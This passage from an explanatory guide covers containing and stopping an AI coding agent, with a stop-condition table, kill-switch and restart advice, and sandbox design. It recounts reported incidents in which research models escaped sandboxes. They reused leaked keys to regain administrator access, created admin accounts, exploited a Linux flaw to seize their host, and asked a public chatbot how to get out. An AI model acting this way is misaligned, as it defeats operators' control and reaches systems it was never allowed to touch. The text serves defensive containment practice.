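| Use of the decoy credential, or an attempt to enter another machine | The harness stops the virtual machine and revokes its credentials | Two developers, once they know the cause |
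| A wrong result from the test script | The agent doesn't start | The developer responsible for that limit |

Any developer should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. If a developer stops it at two in the morning over a false alarm, the shop loses a few hours of bug fixing, but ignoring a real alarm could mean losing the source code. Restarting the agent should be harder, and the shop's developers should first be able to explain how it got past a limit and why it tried. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July after fixing one flaw, before the people in charge understood how the agents had been using the service.

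Responders should save a copy of the virtual machine before deleting it, and replace any keys the agent could have read. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Stopping every copy of a model can be difficult in a large organisation. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to track and stop models across its research infrastructure. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if Control Room goes down, so the system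 follows the principle of deny by default.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a program triggers the stop. On 27 June the staff chose not to use a stop switch, so a faster one would have made no difference. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This removes the wait for someone to decide when one of the clearest warning signs appears. The shop can also stop a job automatically when its decoy credential is used, and should occasionally practise a stop to find out how long it takes.

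In *What Would It Take to Restart?*, Zinner (2026) asks whether an AI company should decide alone when to resume after losing control of a model. The question is harder for an AI company than for the shop because a mistaken restart can harm outsiders, as the one in July did.

### Whether sandboxes will hold against better models

Zinner's question followed another escape at OpenAI, which happened after the company had strengthened its sandboxes. On 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It couldn't reach any search engine, but it found that a supporting network service was still available and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Fourteen of its later questions contained clues about the author, and four asked how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

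This did far less damage than the July incident, but the model again found a route through a service that nobody had treated as a way out. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results support a researcher's view, quoted in Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

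More capable models can help developers find flaws before an untrusted agent does, and developers can repeat the search after every update. But greater capability can also help the agent, which needs only one chain of usable flaws, so developers have to find and fix them all. Developers also have less time to install fixes. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents adapted a recently published attack on Linux and used it to take control of the machine they were running on.

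A flaw is harder to exploit when the sandbox has fewer connections and runs less software, so removing a service is usually safer than adding a filter to it. The harm from an escape also depends on what the agent can reach outside the sandbox. The shop's virtual machine runs on a host with nothing else of value, and the credentials for the customer database are kept elsewhere. An agent that escaped would still have to break into another system to reach the customer data.

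This arrangement is probably strong enough today for the bug-fixing agent, because the shop uses a released model with its production safeguards, limits how long the agent can work and never asks it to attack anything. An agent that tests the shop's own security would need stronger protections, because its job is to find and exploit flaws. It should run on a separate machine with no route to the internet or the live shop, and a developer should watch it while it works.
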